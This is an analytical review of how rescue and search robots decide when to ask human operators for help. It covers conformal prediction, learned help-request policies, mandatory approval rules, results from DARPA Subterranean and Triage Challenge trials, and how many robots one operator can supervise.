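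This method can't catch a mistake that the software makes with high confidence. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, could still choose one of a robot's possible actions when all of them were wrong.

A robot's risk estimates can also become unreliable outside the conditions it trained in. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its software predicted at least 99.3% of failures. On a physical test rig, the predicted risk rose before failures but also during successful runs, often past the 50% level that triggered a warning.

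### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to build a set of options that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, used such sets. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. If designers choose an error rate of 10%, the right action should be missing from the set at most 10% of the time, so they can limit how often the robot is wrong without asking.

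To find the cutoff for including an action in the set, designers need practice cases with known answers. If they have 99 practice routes, they find the worst score the right action got at any step of each route. They rank these 99 scores from best to worst and use the 90th as the cutoff. On a new route of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that the set will contain the right action at every step.

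Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, developed this whole-route method for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. The usual method treats each step separately, although one wrong turn changes everything the robot sees afterwards. For one navigation program with a 90% target, the usual method's sets of possible actions included the right one at only 85% of steps. The whole-route method's sets included it at about 97%, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7, which would make the robot ask for help more often.

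They then simulated help requests with the same program, varying how many options the robot would tolerate before it asked.

| The robot asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of options (it never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Gaining the last 7.7 percentage points of success more than doubled how often the robot asked for help. The helper was a program that knew the whole building and never made mistakes, so a human operator would probably do worse. With a limit of 8 or 15 options, the robot often acts on its first choice while others remain plausible, so its actual error rate can exceed the chosen one.

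The guarantee also requires new routes to resemble the practice routes. Feliren and colleagues report that in buildings new to the robots, the chance of covering every step fell below the target in all but one condition. Routes through a collapsed building are likely to differ even more from the practice routes. And because the error rate is an average over all routes, errors could cluster in the smoke-filled rooms where they do the most harm.

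Yuan and colleagues make a robot's requests for help more useful by adding "none of the above" to its options. If several actions remain plausible, the robot asks a question, such as which side to place an object on. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements. Separating the two kinds of request would help a busy rescue operator, who can answer a question in seconds but may need minutes to take over.

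Conformal prediction can also limit false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs, so that no more than a chosen share of similar runs trigger an alarm. This does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

### States a robot cannot reverse

Some methods are designed to detect trouble that a robot can't undo by itself. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues developed an early version for robots that learn by trial and error. When a simulated robot got stuck, for example by pushing an object out of reach, it asked a person to reset it and to label which of its earlier states were already irreversible.

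Every state after the point of no return is also irreversible, so the person can find that point by repeatedly halving the record. This takes about ten labels for a record of 1,000 states. The robot uses the labels to avoid irreversible states and to recognise when it has entered one. On difficult object-handling tasks, it needed only about 100 interventions in three million training steps.

However, this robot learns by getting stuck, and a rescue team can't risk that in a flooded mine. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learning program must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An action it has never tried could be harmless or fatal, and without further assumptions, the program can't tell which from its experience.

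*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that a program can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. The program asks a mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. The paper proves that, over time, the rate at which the program asks for help and its average shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero.

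This result is important for machines that work for years, but it has little bearing on a one-hour mission in a new place, where almost everything may be unfamiliar. The assumption about similarity can also fail. A solid floor and a thin one with a hole beneath it may look the same in a laser scan. *Physical AI* gives the more practical advice to resolve any doubt before an irreversible step. A robot should therefore ask for help at the top of a steep ramp, before it starts down.

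### Self-assessment of competence

A robot can be certain about its next move and still be unlikely to finish its mission. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues define self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can do a task in a given setting. The standard for success may include a time limit, so a robot that will reach a room an hour late can count as incompetent even if it drives perfectly.

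*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes one way to keep such an assessment up to date. Before a mission, the robot simulates the task many times and calculates its confidence in an acceptable outcome, such as finishing within 60 seconds. During the mission, it compares its observations with the simulations' predictions. If an observation is surprising enough, the robot runs new simulations and reports its confidence to the operator on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". This method takes less computing than constant simulation. The new simulations can also show that a route is easier than expected, in which case the operator could leave the robot alone for longer.

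In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measure a robot's competence by how its software works out its movements. The software starts with a random movement and improves it step by step. In situations that its training covered well, the improvement follows a predictable pattern. If the pattern breaks several times in a row, an expert takes over, and the recording of the expert's intervention becomes training data for the next version.

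A robot's self-assessment is only as accurate as the model behind it. If its simulations represent a weak floor as solid, its confidence will stay high until the floor gives way. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that checks the first. One of its inputs is how far the current situation is from the nearest training examples. This may reveal overconfidence in an unfamiliar place, but not a hidden fault in a place that looks familiar.

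### A policy that learns when help is useful

Under most of these rules, a robot asks for help when it is in trouble, on the assumption that a person can improve matters. But the study of operator skill in simulated tunnels showed that human help isn't always useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used data from that study to train a robot to ask for help when it is likely to be useful.

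At each moment, the robot chooses whether to continue exploring or request help. Its inputs are maps of the nearby ground and the recent history of its speed, changes in position, explored area and time since the last alert. The history helps it distinguish a short pause from a long decline.

A neural network uses these inputs to estimate the value of each choice, meaning the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The robot makes the choice with the higher value. The network also predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how useful help will be. These auxiliary predictions don't directly determine the choice, but learning to make them helps the network pick out information that matters for it.

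The reward depends on the area explored and what happens after an alert.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new area | +1 |
| The robot explores no new area | −1 |
| It asks, the operator steps in, and the explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ) |
| It asks, the operator steps in, and there is no progress | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
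| It asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

If Δ is in square metres, the robot earns a reward of about 7.2 for gaining half a square metre after an intervention and about 10.9 for gaining five. It therefore gets most of the reward for making any progress at all.

The robot learned offline, meaning it trained only on recordings. The recordings came from 134 simulated episodes, to which the researchers added interventions from models of novice and expert operators. They cut the episodes into more than 99,000 training sequences, but these are less varied than the number suggests because they cover only four kinds of tunnel problem.

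Offline learning can overestimate the value of choices that rarely appear in the recordings, because they provide little evidence to correct the estimate. For example, if the recordings contained almost no requests for help on open ground, the network might assign far too high a value to asking there. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of these rare choices.

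Using the learned policy in simulation, the robot explored 232 square metres with expert helpers and 217 with novices. It explored 199 and 190 using a threshold rule that raised an alert when the robot moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds, or explored no new area for 10 seconds. A rule much simpler than the learned policy used only the two auxiliary predictions, and asked for help when predicted progress was below 0.2 and predicted usefulness was above 0.2. With this rule, the robot explored 219 and 205 square metres, achieving more than half of the learned policy's improvement over the threshold rule.

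The researchers also replayed 40 randomly selected robot states with and without help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is the study's most direct evidence that help caused progress, because the replays without help show what the robot would have done alone. But the comparison doesn't show that the policy chose the best moments to ask, and the human helpers were simulated.

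### The trial with a real robot

Twenty people then supervised a Spot robot as it explored an outdoor course. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. When the robot needed help, they placed waypoints. They also had to check the objects it detected, as a rescue operator would.

| Average result | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
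|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alert success rate | None | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Progress per alert (m²) | None | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with learned alerts than with threshold alerts, and 19% more than with no alerts. Both differences and the reductions in workload were statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly, and participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Several said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects.

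The increase in explored area is good evidence for the learned policy because every participant tried all three conditions. Progress per alert is weaker evidence because it divides explored area by the number of alerts, so it rises when there are fewer alerts, even with no extra exploration. If the threshold rule had explored the same 596 square metres with only 10.7 alerts, its ratio would have risen from 35 to 56. The learned policy's ratio, also calculated from the averages, is 63, so having fewer alerts accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference.

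The alert success rate has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues counted an alert as successful if a person intervened and the robot then made measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Threshold alerts came about every 35 seconds and learned alerts about every 56 seconds, so the robot had more time to make progress after a learned alert.

The reward can also give an intervention credit for progress that the robot would have made alone. Suppose a robot is about to free itself when it asks for help. The operator sets a waypoint, the robot gets moving and the reward is at least 6, although the waypoint made no difference. A better reward would subtract the progress expected without help. The 40-state comparison provides this kind of information, but the researchers used it to evaluate the policy, not to train it.

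The participants were mostly novices, so the trial can't show whether experienced operators would benefit as much. It also tested only one threshold rule on the real robot. A rule with a 30-second wait would probably have raised fewer alerts too, and might have narrowed the gap.

The trial's biggest limitation for rescue work is that it measured explored area rather than avoided harm. The reward has no term for a fall, a collision or an injured survivor. A robot making rapid progress would appear to need no help, even if it were heading toward an unstable wall.

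### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many unnecessary alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. Jiang and colleagues cite it as a reason to limit requests, but their ten-minute sessions were too short to show whether the learned policy prevents it. An operator who received threshold alerts at the same rate for an eight-hour shift would get more than 800.

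False alarms are hard to avoid when real failures are rare. When the robot arm failed in 137 of 1,000 attempts, about two-thirds of its monitor's alarms were correct. If a better robot failed in only ten of 1,000 attempts, the same monitor would raise about nine correct alarms and 72 false ones. An operator could reasonably start to ignore the monitor, even though it was as accurate as before.

A team that improves its robots should recheck their alarm thresholds. It can also reserve sounds for urgent requests and put the others in a list. Each request should include the reason and a picture so that the operator can dismiss a false one quickly. Reviewers should track how often operators dismiss alerts and how long they take to answer. If response times get longer during a shift, the robots may be asking too often.

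### Why approval needs a separate rule

A policy that learns when help is useful can't determine when approval is mandatory. Suppose a commander must approve entry to every damaged building and approves 99 out of 100 requests. The robot would usually make good progress without asking, so the policy would learn that asking rarely helps. The better it learned this, the less often it would ask, even at the one building where the commander would refuse because a crew is working under a wall that the robot could bring down.

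More training data wouldn't solve this. The commander's approval is mandatory because the commander is responsible for the people inside, and the robot's speed, maps and exploration history contain no information about that responsibility. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because it allows a set rate of errors and the rule requires approval every time.

Before each action, the robot can check a list of actions that need approval. Designers could instead add a large penalty for entering without approval, but they would need the same list to apply it. The learned policy should control only optional requests, and it should not be able to remove an item from the list or treat a high predicted chance of success as permission.

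### When nobody answers

In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues and Feliren and colleagues, someone always answered the robot's requests. Real operators may be busy, and a robot underground may have no radio link. The learned policy has no fallback in either case, because it can only continue or ask. Its reward gives a stuck robot +1 for a request even if nobody answers, the same as for exploring new ground.

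The robot first needs to check whether its request arrived. If the base station automatically confirms every message, the robot can distinguish a busy operator from a broken link. When the operator is busy, the base station can repeat the alert or send it to someone else. When the link is down, repeating the request from the same place will rarely help, so the robot has to move or wait for another robot to come within range and carry the message.

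It then has four options.

| Response | When it is safe | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all movement | Any movement could cause harm, and the robot is stable without power | A drone is in the air, a legged robot would collapse, or the robot would block an escape route |
| Hold position with the power on | The ground is stable, the battery is sufficient, and an answer may still arrive | Fire, water or falling debris is approaching |
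| Continue within limits | The robot has other approved work, and the problem doesn't affect that work | The robot is damaged or has lost track of its position |
| Return to contact | The route back is known and passable, and the battery will last | The route has changed, or moving would disturb debris around a survivor |

The right response depends on what the robot was asking. If it wanted permission to push open a door, it can leave the door alone and search other rooms. If it has lost track of its position, searching elsewhere or heading back could make things worse, so it should stay where it is. A robot that finds a survivor beyond radio range should usually return to where it can make contact, because nobody else knows about the survivor until the robot reports.

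A robot that waits also has to keep enough power to get back into contact. The longest it can wait is its remaining battery time, minus the time needed to return, minus a reserve. With 20 minutes of power, an eight-minute return and a four-minute reserve, it can wait for eight minutes. It should leave sooner if smoke or water could block the route.

The team has to choose these responses before the mission and decide how the robot should treat silence for each kind of request. If the robot asks for optional help and gets no answer, it can carry on with work the team has already approved. If it asks for mandatory approval, it must treat silence as a refusal, however long it has waited.

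## What operators added in field trials

Running the same search with and without an operator is the most direct way to measure what the operator adds. Robinson and colleagues did this with the Australian team's robots after the final of the Subterranean Challenge, and released their results in 2022. They analysed 16 missions totalling ten hours. The results reflect how autonomous the robots were at that time, and newer robots may not need help in the same places.

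### Four runs in a cave

When DARPA cancelled the cave round of its competition, the Australian team held its own in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland. The researchers later studied the logs of four one-hour runs to see when operators had intervened and what the interventions had achieved.

The team found 16 of 44 objects, four in each of four runs. The ground robots detected 14, and the operators identified the other two by inspecting the map. Operators drove the robots for less than nine minutes in four hours, mainly to send them into new areas. Robinson and colleagues say this redirection helped in two of the four runs and led to two extra detections.

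Two extra objects would be a good result for nine minutes of driving, but nobody knows whether the robots would have reached the same places later anyway. All four runs also ended with the same score, including the one in which the robots travelled least. Because the operators had intervened so little and the scores were so similar, the researchers thought the robots might be able to search without human direction, and designed an experiment to test this.

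### Twelve missions on a test course

The experiment took place over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, on courses that included a tunnel, ramps, stairs, rocks and a playground. Each day, staff rearranged fences, barriers and barrels to make a new course with 16 objects: four ropes, four helmets, three backpacks, two drills, a fire extinguisher, a vent and a mannequin representing a survivor. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot. Missions 3 and 4 added a second Spot.

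Two expert operators each ran two 30-minute missions on every course. They could direct the robots as much as they liked in the odd-numbered missions, but had to let them explore alone in the even-numbered ones.

When the robots explored alone, the operator still sent them to a common starting point, then checked and submitted what they detected. A safety observer followed each robot and could stop it, and the team had placed the radio relays in advance. The experiment therefore measured what operators added by directing robots, and provides little evidence of how the robots would perform without people.

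Operators who had control could direct the robots and also correct detections that had the wrong label or position. The rules for the autonomous missions prohibited these corrections. After Mission 1, an operator said he had scored at least one point by clicking around the map to locate an object that the robot had misplaced. After Mission 4, an operator noticed that an object the detector had missed was visible in another image. Some of the operators' advantage may therefore have come from better checking, which a person could do without directing a robot.

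The order of the missions is another complication. By the time the robots searched a course alone, the operator had already found most of the objects on it. He couldn't use that knowledge to steer the robots, but it could have helped him recognise correct detections faster, which would favour the autonomous missions. The robots had also already worked for half an hour and may have been in slightly worse condition, which would count against those missions. The experiment can't show how large either effect was.

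### Objects found

The 2022 preprint gives totals of 90 objects with operator control and 81 without it, out of 96 each, but the results for individual missions add up to 90 and 79. The two extra objects probably come from Mission 8, in which the operator reviewed and submitted two objects just after the 30-minute limit. Robinson and colleagues say they did not score these objects, but the total of 81 is correct only if it includes them.

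| Missions | Course | With operator control | Robots alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **79** | **11** |

The robots found more objects with an operator than alone in three of the six pairs, and the same number in the other three. If operator control made no difference, the three untied pairs would still all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence that operators help.

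Operators also had little chance to improve the score on these courses. In 11 of the 12 missions, the team found at least 13 of the 16 objects, compared with just over a third of the objects in the caves. When robots find everything alone, as they did in Mission 12, an operator can't improve the score. Operators could add more where robots miss more objects, provided that the operators can see enough to help.

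### One narrow gap

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 extra objects. An added obstacle had left only a narrow gap leading to part of the course. After 12.5 minutes, the team with an operator had found seven objects and the robots alone had found six. The team with an operator found seven more in the next eight minutes, while the robots alone found only one more in the rest of the mission.

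A safety observer stopped one of the robots in Mission 6 after it caught on temporary fencing. This took a third of the team out of action for about the last seven minutes. By then the robots had already gone ten minutes without finding anything, and that gap was probably the main cause of the low score.

Something similar happened in Missions 3 and 4, although the effect was smaller. After 13 and a half minutes, the robots working alone had found 13 objects and the team with an operator had found 11. The robots working alone then found nothing more, while the team with an operator found the five objects it was missing in about four minutes. In both cases the robots started well without direction, but an operator was better at getting them to the places they had missed.

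These results suggest that an operator is most valuable on the few occasions when robots stop making useful progress. Operators added an average of 1.8 objects per mission, but no pair differed by close to that amount. Half didn't differ at all, and one differed by seven. The lowest scores are more informative, at 14 with operator control and seven without it. A rescue service that looked only at a typical mission might conclude that it didn't need an operator, and then miss half of what it was looking for when a passage was blocked.

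However, chance may also have contributed to the low score in Mission 6. Robots working alone on the same course in Mission 8 found 14 objects, twice as many as in Mission 6. If they had done as well in Mission 6, the totals would have been 90 and 86. Autonomous robots could evidently either succeed on this course or get into serious difficulty.

Six autonomous missions, one of which had a bad result, are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Even if every mission had been equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from less than 1% to 64%. A service would need many more trials in varied places to decide how much it gains from keeping an operator ready to help.

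### Ground covered and speed

Robots with an operator also covered more ground and made their first detection sooner, but the operators were slower to check what they found.

| Measure | With operator control | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Total distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |

Teams with an operator covered 11% more area and travelled 14% further than the robots alone. Robinson and colleagues report 10.6% and 12.7% because they divide each difference by the average of the two conditions. Most of the extra area probably came from Missions 5 and 6, since the researchers describe coverage in the other pairs as similar or equivalent by the end.

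The extra distance is harder to interpret. A robot travels further if it reaches a new part of the course or if an operator sends it back and forth. In Missions 9 to 12, one team in each pair travelled further than the other, yet both covered about the same area.

Teams with an operator made their first detection sooner in all six pairs of missions, a more consistent result than the scores. But their lead was only three or four seconds in the last two pairs, and the instruction to gather the robots at a common starting point may have delayed the autonomous missions. Neither type of team always finished the search faster. In Missions 1 and 2, both teams found 15 objects, but the team with an operator did so nearly nine minutes sooner. In Missions 11 and 12, both found all 16, and the robots alone took almost four minutes less.

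An early detection helps a survivor only if somebody looks at it. With operator control, robots detected the mannequin after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds, about 54 seconds sooner than robots working alone. But the operator first looked at the detection after an average of 6 minutes 13 seconds, 17 seconds later than in the autonomous missions.

Much of this delay came from Mission 1, when the detection went unviewed for more than ten minutes. Excluding Missions 1 and 2, operators who directed the robots looked at the mannequin 27 seconds sooner on average than those who did not. During the autonomous missions, the operators also already knew where the mannequin was. The delay is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a survivor would wait.

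Robinson and colleagues suggest that an operator might have to give up some control of the robots to respond faster. A second person could also take over checking detections, but the experiment tested neither arrangement.

The operators reported a higher workload when they could direct the robots, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. One operator said watching an autonomous mission was less stressful but more frustrating, because he wanted to help. He also worried less about the robots because safety observers were following them. An operator without that support would probably find either kind of mission more demanding. All the ratings came from the same two people, so the results don't show how other operators would feel.

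### Emergency stops

The researchers counted two safety-related events with operator control and three without it. They call these events emergency stops, although in one case a robot fell and nobody pressed the stop button.

| Mission | Who directed the robots | What happened | Robot time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Robots alone | A robot caught on equipment | 6 min 34 s |
| 2 | Robots alone | A robot fell | 12 min 53 s |
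| 3 | Operator | An observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp before it could fall | 2 min 41 s |
| 6 | Robots alone | A robot pulled on temporary fencing | 7 min 15 s |
| 7 | Operator | A robot fell into a ditch | 10 min 30 s |

The five events split three to two, as evenly as five can, so they provide no real evidence that operators made the missions safer. Robots working without operators lost nearly 27 minutes, compared with 13 for those with operators, but one early fall could account for the difference. Because the affected robots stayed out of action until the mission ended, the time lost depended mostly on when the event happened, not on how serious it was.

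The result also depends on what counts as a safety-related event. The researchers left out the stop in the staging area in Mission 8 and a brief stop in Mission 6, when a robot came too close to charging equipment. Including them would change the totals to two and five, which looks worse for the robots alone, but both stops happened in areas the team used to prepare its equipment.

The safety observers made the outcomes less serious in both conditions. Nobody can tell whether the robot on the ramp would have fallen or reached the top. In a real collapsed building, no observer could walk beside the robot, and a remote operator might not see the danger in time. One operator admitted that in some places he wouldn't know enough about the surroundings to protect a robot.

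### How watching the robots changed the operators

Both operators were very experienced, but they were still surprised by what the robots could do alone. In interviews after the missions, they reported trusting the robots more and wanting to intervene less. After Mission 8, one said the lesson was to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear-cut reason to step in. After Mission 12, an operator thought the robots had covered the course faster than he had, and they had in fact finished finding the objects sooner.

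Their trust was partly justified. In the five pairs other than Missions 5 and 6, the robots found 72 of 80 objects on their own and 76 when an operator could direct them. An operator who constantly corrected the robots in those missions would have gained little, and could have spent the time checking detections.

A good result doesn't show that the robots recognised the danger, though an operator who saw only the final score might think it did. After Mission 10, an operator said that a Spot would almost certainly have fallen catastrophically if it had entered the playground. He thought it was lucky that the software had sent the robot elsewhere, and said he would trust it more if he knew it could recognise such a place as dangerous.

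A risky plan can also score well. In Mission 4, one Spot cleared the whole tunnel by itself. The operator was impressed, but said he would normally have sent a second robot in case something happened to the first. Because nothing went wrong, a second robot would not have raised the score. In Mission 7, a Spot fell, and an operator concluded that he should always have another robot follow it.

The interviews are good evidence of what these operators thought, but weaker evidence of how they would behave. The researchers did not report measuring trust before and after the missions, or show that the operators intervened less as the experiment went on. One operator was also on the team that set up the experiment. A longer trial could test whether operators who have watched autonomous missions avoid unnecessary interventions without missing necessary ones.

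The operators' own rule was to trust the robots, with some exceptions. They still wanted to watch narrow gaps, redirect robots that had missed a whole area, and act if a robot was doing something harmful. Mission 6 supports those exceptions. Other operators could reasonably trust robots on the kinds of ground where the robots have a good record, and look closely when they stop finding new areas.

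### The Triage Challenge in 2025

The Triage Challenge provides more recent field results but doesn't repeat the Australian comparison. Its 2025 event required teams to operate with full autonomy in two scenarios, a plane crash and a night ambush, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page. Each run lasted less than 30 minutes. The nine teams' total scores ranged from 0 to 728. The University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout found the most casualties but came second with 630 points. It missed first place because most of the available points depended on assessing casualties' condition.

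Since every team had to use full autonomy, the scores can't show what an operator would have added. DARPA published points for each team and run, but not how often people reset, stopped or otherwise helped a robot. The rules allowed teams to replace batteries during a run. Replacing a battery is planned interaction, and it could be mission-necessary if the robot would otherwise run out of power before it reached the last casualties.

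The scoring also makes the results a poor test of whether a person should check the robots' reports. A correct answer about whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned four points, and a wrong one lost two. A robot that guessed at random would average one point per casualty, because it would be right half the time. This is a reasonable way to encourage teams to submit complete reports, but a medic could lose time acting on a guess.

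Descriptions of the robots show why "full autonomy" needs a closer look. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe the system they built at the University of Pennsylvania for the first two years of the competition, with drones that locate casualties and wheeled robots that assess them. A user sends a trigger when the robot is in the right position beside a casualty, and the robot then records 10 to 15 seconds of data to estimate heart rate or breathing rate.

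Sending a trigger takes very little time, but somebody has to judge that the robot is in the right place. If an operator did this for each of 20 casualties, they would make 20 planned decisions without driving the robot, and a measure of teleoperation would count none of them. To find out how autonomous the robots were, a researcher would need to know who sent each trigger and whether the robot could have chosen the moment itself.

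The system also moves some human work from the operator to the first responders. They can carry Android devices with a map that colours each casualty's icon by the severity of the injuries. Selecting an icon opens an image and a full report. Hughes and colleagues designed this to help responders decide where to go. But a log of the operator's commands wouldn't include the time responders spend reading reports or questioning a doubtful one.

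Field reports can also give a flattering picture if they focus on the runs that worked. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* describes robots assessing casualties without human intervention in a battlefield scenario and a convoy ambush. Technical problems in a plane-crash scenario left too little data for a complete analysis. Leaving that scenario out was reasonable for a study of diagnostic accuracy, but a rescue service would want to know what went wrong and whether an operator could have fixed it.

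### Robots and medics in the 2026 final

The November 2026 final, at the Disaster City training site in Texas, tested robots alone and then with medics. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page describes separate tests of finding casualties, assessing them rapidly, identifying injuries and measuring vital signs. Teams that passed these tests at full autonomy could go on to work with medics in darkness, smoke and fire, with some casualties hidden indoors.

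Half of the score for this joint exercise depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and assessed casualties. Another 20% depended on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated in time, and the remaining 30% on decisions about evacuation. This scoring reflects a real rescue better than counting objects does, because finding a casualty helps only if treatment follows.

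Teams also earned a 15-point bonus if their robots were in autonomous mode for at least 60% of the scenario. In a 30-minute scenario, operators could have controlled the robots for 12 minutes and still earned it. A team that never controlled its robots would have received the same bonus, so the bonus can't show which robots needed the least help.

The definition of "autonomous mode" could also change the result. When operators had control, the Australian robots spent 70% of their time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy, so they would have passed a 60% threshold only if directed autonomy counted.

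RoboScout's victory, which Violante reports was worth $1.5 million, is good evidence that the team's robots and medics worked well together compared with the other finalists. It doesn't show how much the robots, their operators and the medics each contributed. To find out, DARPA would need to compare medics with and without robots in the same scenario, and robots with and without an operator.

Researchers would also need a record of what everyone did. The simulation platform that Prem Maben and colleagues built logs when an operator looks at a camera, commits to a route or gives a driving command. It combines this log with data on the robot's position and movement. The platform uses the same communication protocol as standard autopilot systems, so it could connect to real drones and ground robots. With a log like this from a field trial, reviewers could see what an operator knew just before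 stepping in, and whether the robot's progress changed afterwards.

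## How many robots one person can oversee

Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 270 seconds. The operator helps it, moves on to a second robot, then a third, and finishes with the tenth after five minutes, just as the first needs attention again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once with acceptable performance, is therefore ten:

Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time = (30 + 270) ÷ 30 = 10

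Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different formula, activity time divided by interaction time, where activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command. A car moves the whole time someone is steering it but can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so its fan-out is very high. By this formula, the robot in the example has a fan-out of ten if it keeps working while the operator helps it, and nine if it stands still.

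Both calculations assume that the robots need help one after another, that switching between them takes no time, that no robot depends on another, and that the operator notices every problem immediately. Real missions violate all of these assumptions, and each violation lowers the number of robots one person can oversee.

### Delays that reduce fan-out

If regaining context after each switch takes 20 seconds, each robot needs 50 seconds of attention instead of 30, and fan-out drops from 10 to 6.4.

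Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays that occur before the operator starts to help. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Their formula adds both delays to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

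The table applies it to the same robot, with illustrative delays.

| What changes | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect timetable | 270 ÷ 30 + 1 | 10 |
| The operator needs 20 s to regain context | 270 ÷ 50 + 1 | 6.4 |
| Problems also go unnoticed for 30 s | 270 ÷ 80 + 1 | 4.4 |
| Robots also wait 20 s while the operator helps others | 270 ÷ 100 + 1 | 3.7 |

The delays total 70 seconds and cut the estimate by almost two-thirds. The last step probably lowers it too much, because the operator is helping one robot while another waits, and the formula counts the same seconds for both robots.

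Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay, averaging 264 seconds. Drones waited 35 seconds for an operator who was busy with another drone, and operators took 82 seconds to deal with a problem once they had selected the drone. Including the delays lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

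The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, though operators still overlooked drones that needed a new route. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, and the researchers counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the software recorded no activity from the operator. Operators may have spent some of that time thinking. Even so, unnoticed problems accounted for so much of the delay that a display may help more by drawing attention to them than by speeding up commands.

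### Waiting in a queue

Robots that need help at random times will sometimes need it together, even if the operator has enough time for all of them on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of the delay:

Average wait = average time to help × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of the operator's time spent on requests. If each request takes 30 seconds on average, 72 requests an hour produce a load of 60%, and a robot waits an average of 45 seconds before the operator turns to it. Increasing the requests by half, to 108 an hour, raises the load to 90% and makes the average wait six times as long, at 270 seconds.

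This textbook model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the operator takes them in order, and that most are quick but a few take much longer. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long.

The model also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. That is reasonable for a call centre with thousands of customers, but a robot waiting for help can't make another request. In a team of six with three robots waiting, only the other three can add to the queue. The next table corrects for this, using robots that work alone for 270 seconds on average and then need 30 seconds of help.

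| Robots | Load if nobody had to wait | Average wait, textbook queue | Average wait, fixed team | Time the operator is busy, fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 45 s | 22 s | 56% |
| 8 | 80% | 120 s | 38 s | 71% |
| 9 | 90% | 270 s | 48 s | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | 61 s | 83% |

One person could therefore run ten of these robots, but each would wait about a minute whenever it needed help. Each would spend 75% of its time working, compared with 90% under the perfect timetable, so the ten would do as much as seven and a half robots working constantly. The operator would also be busier than advisable. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, seven robots are manageable and eight are borderline.

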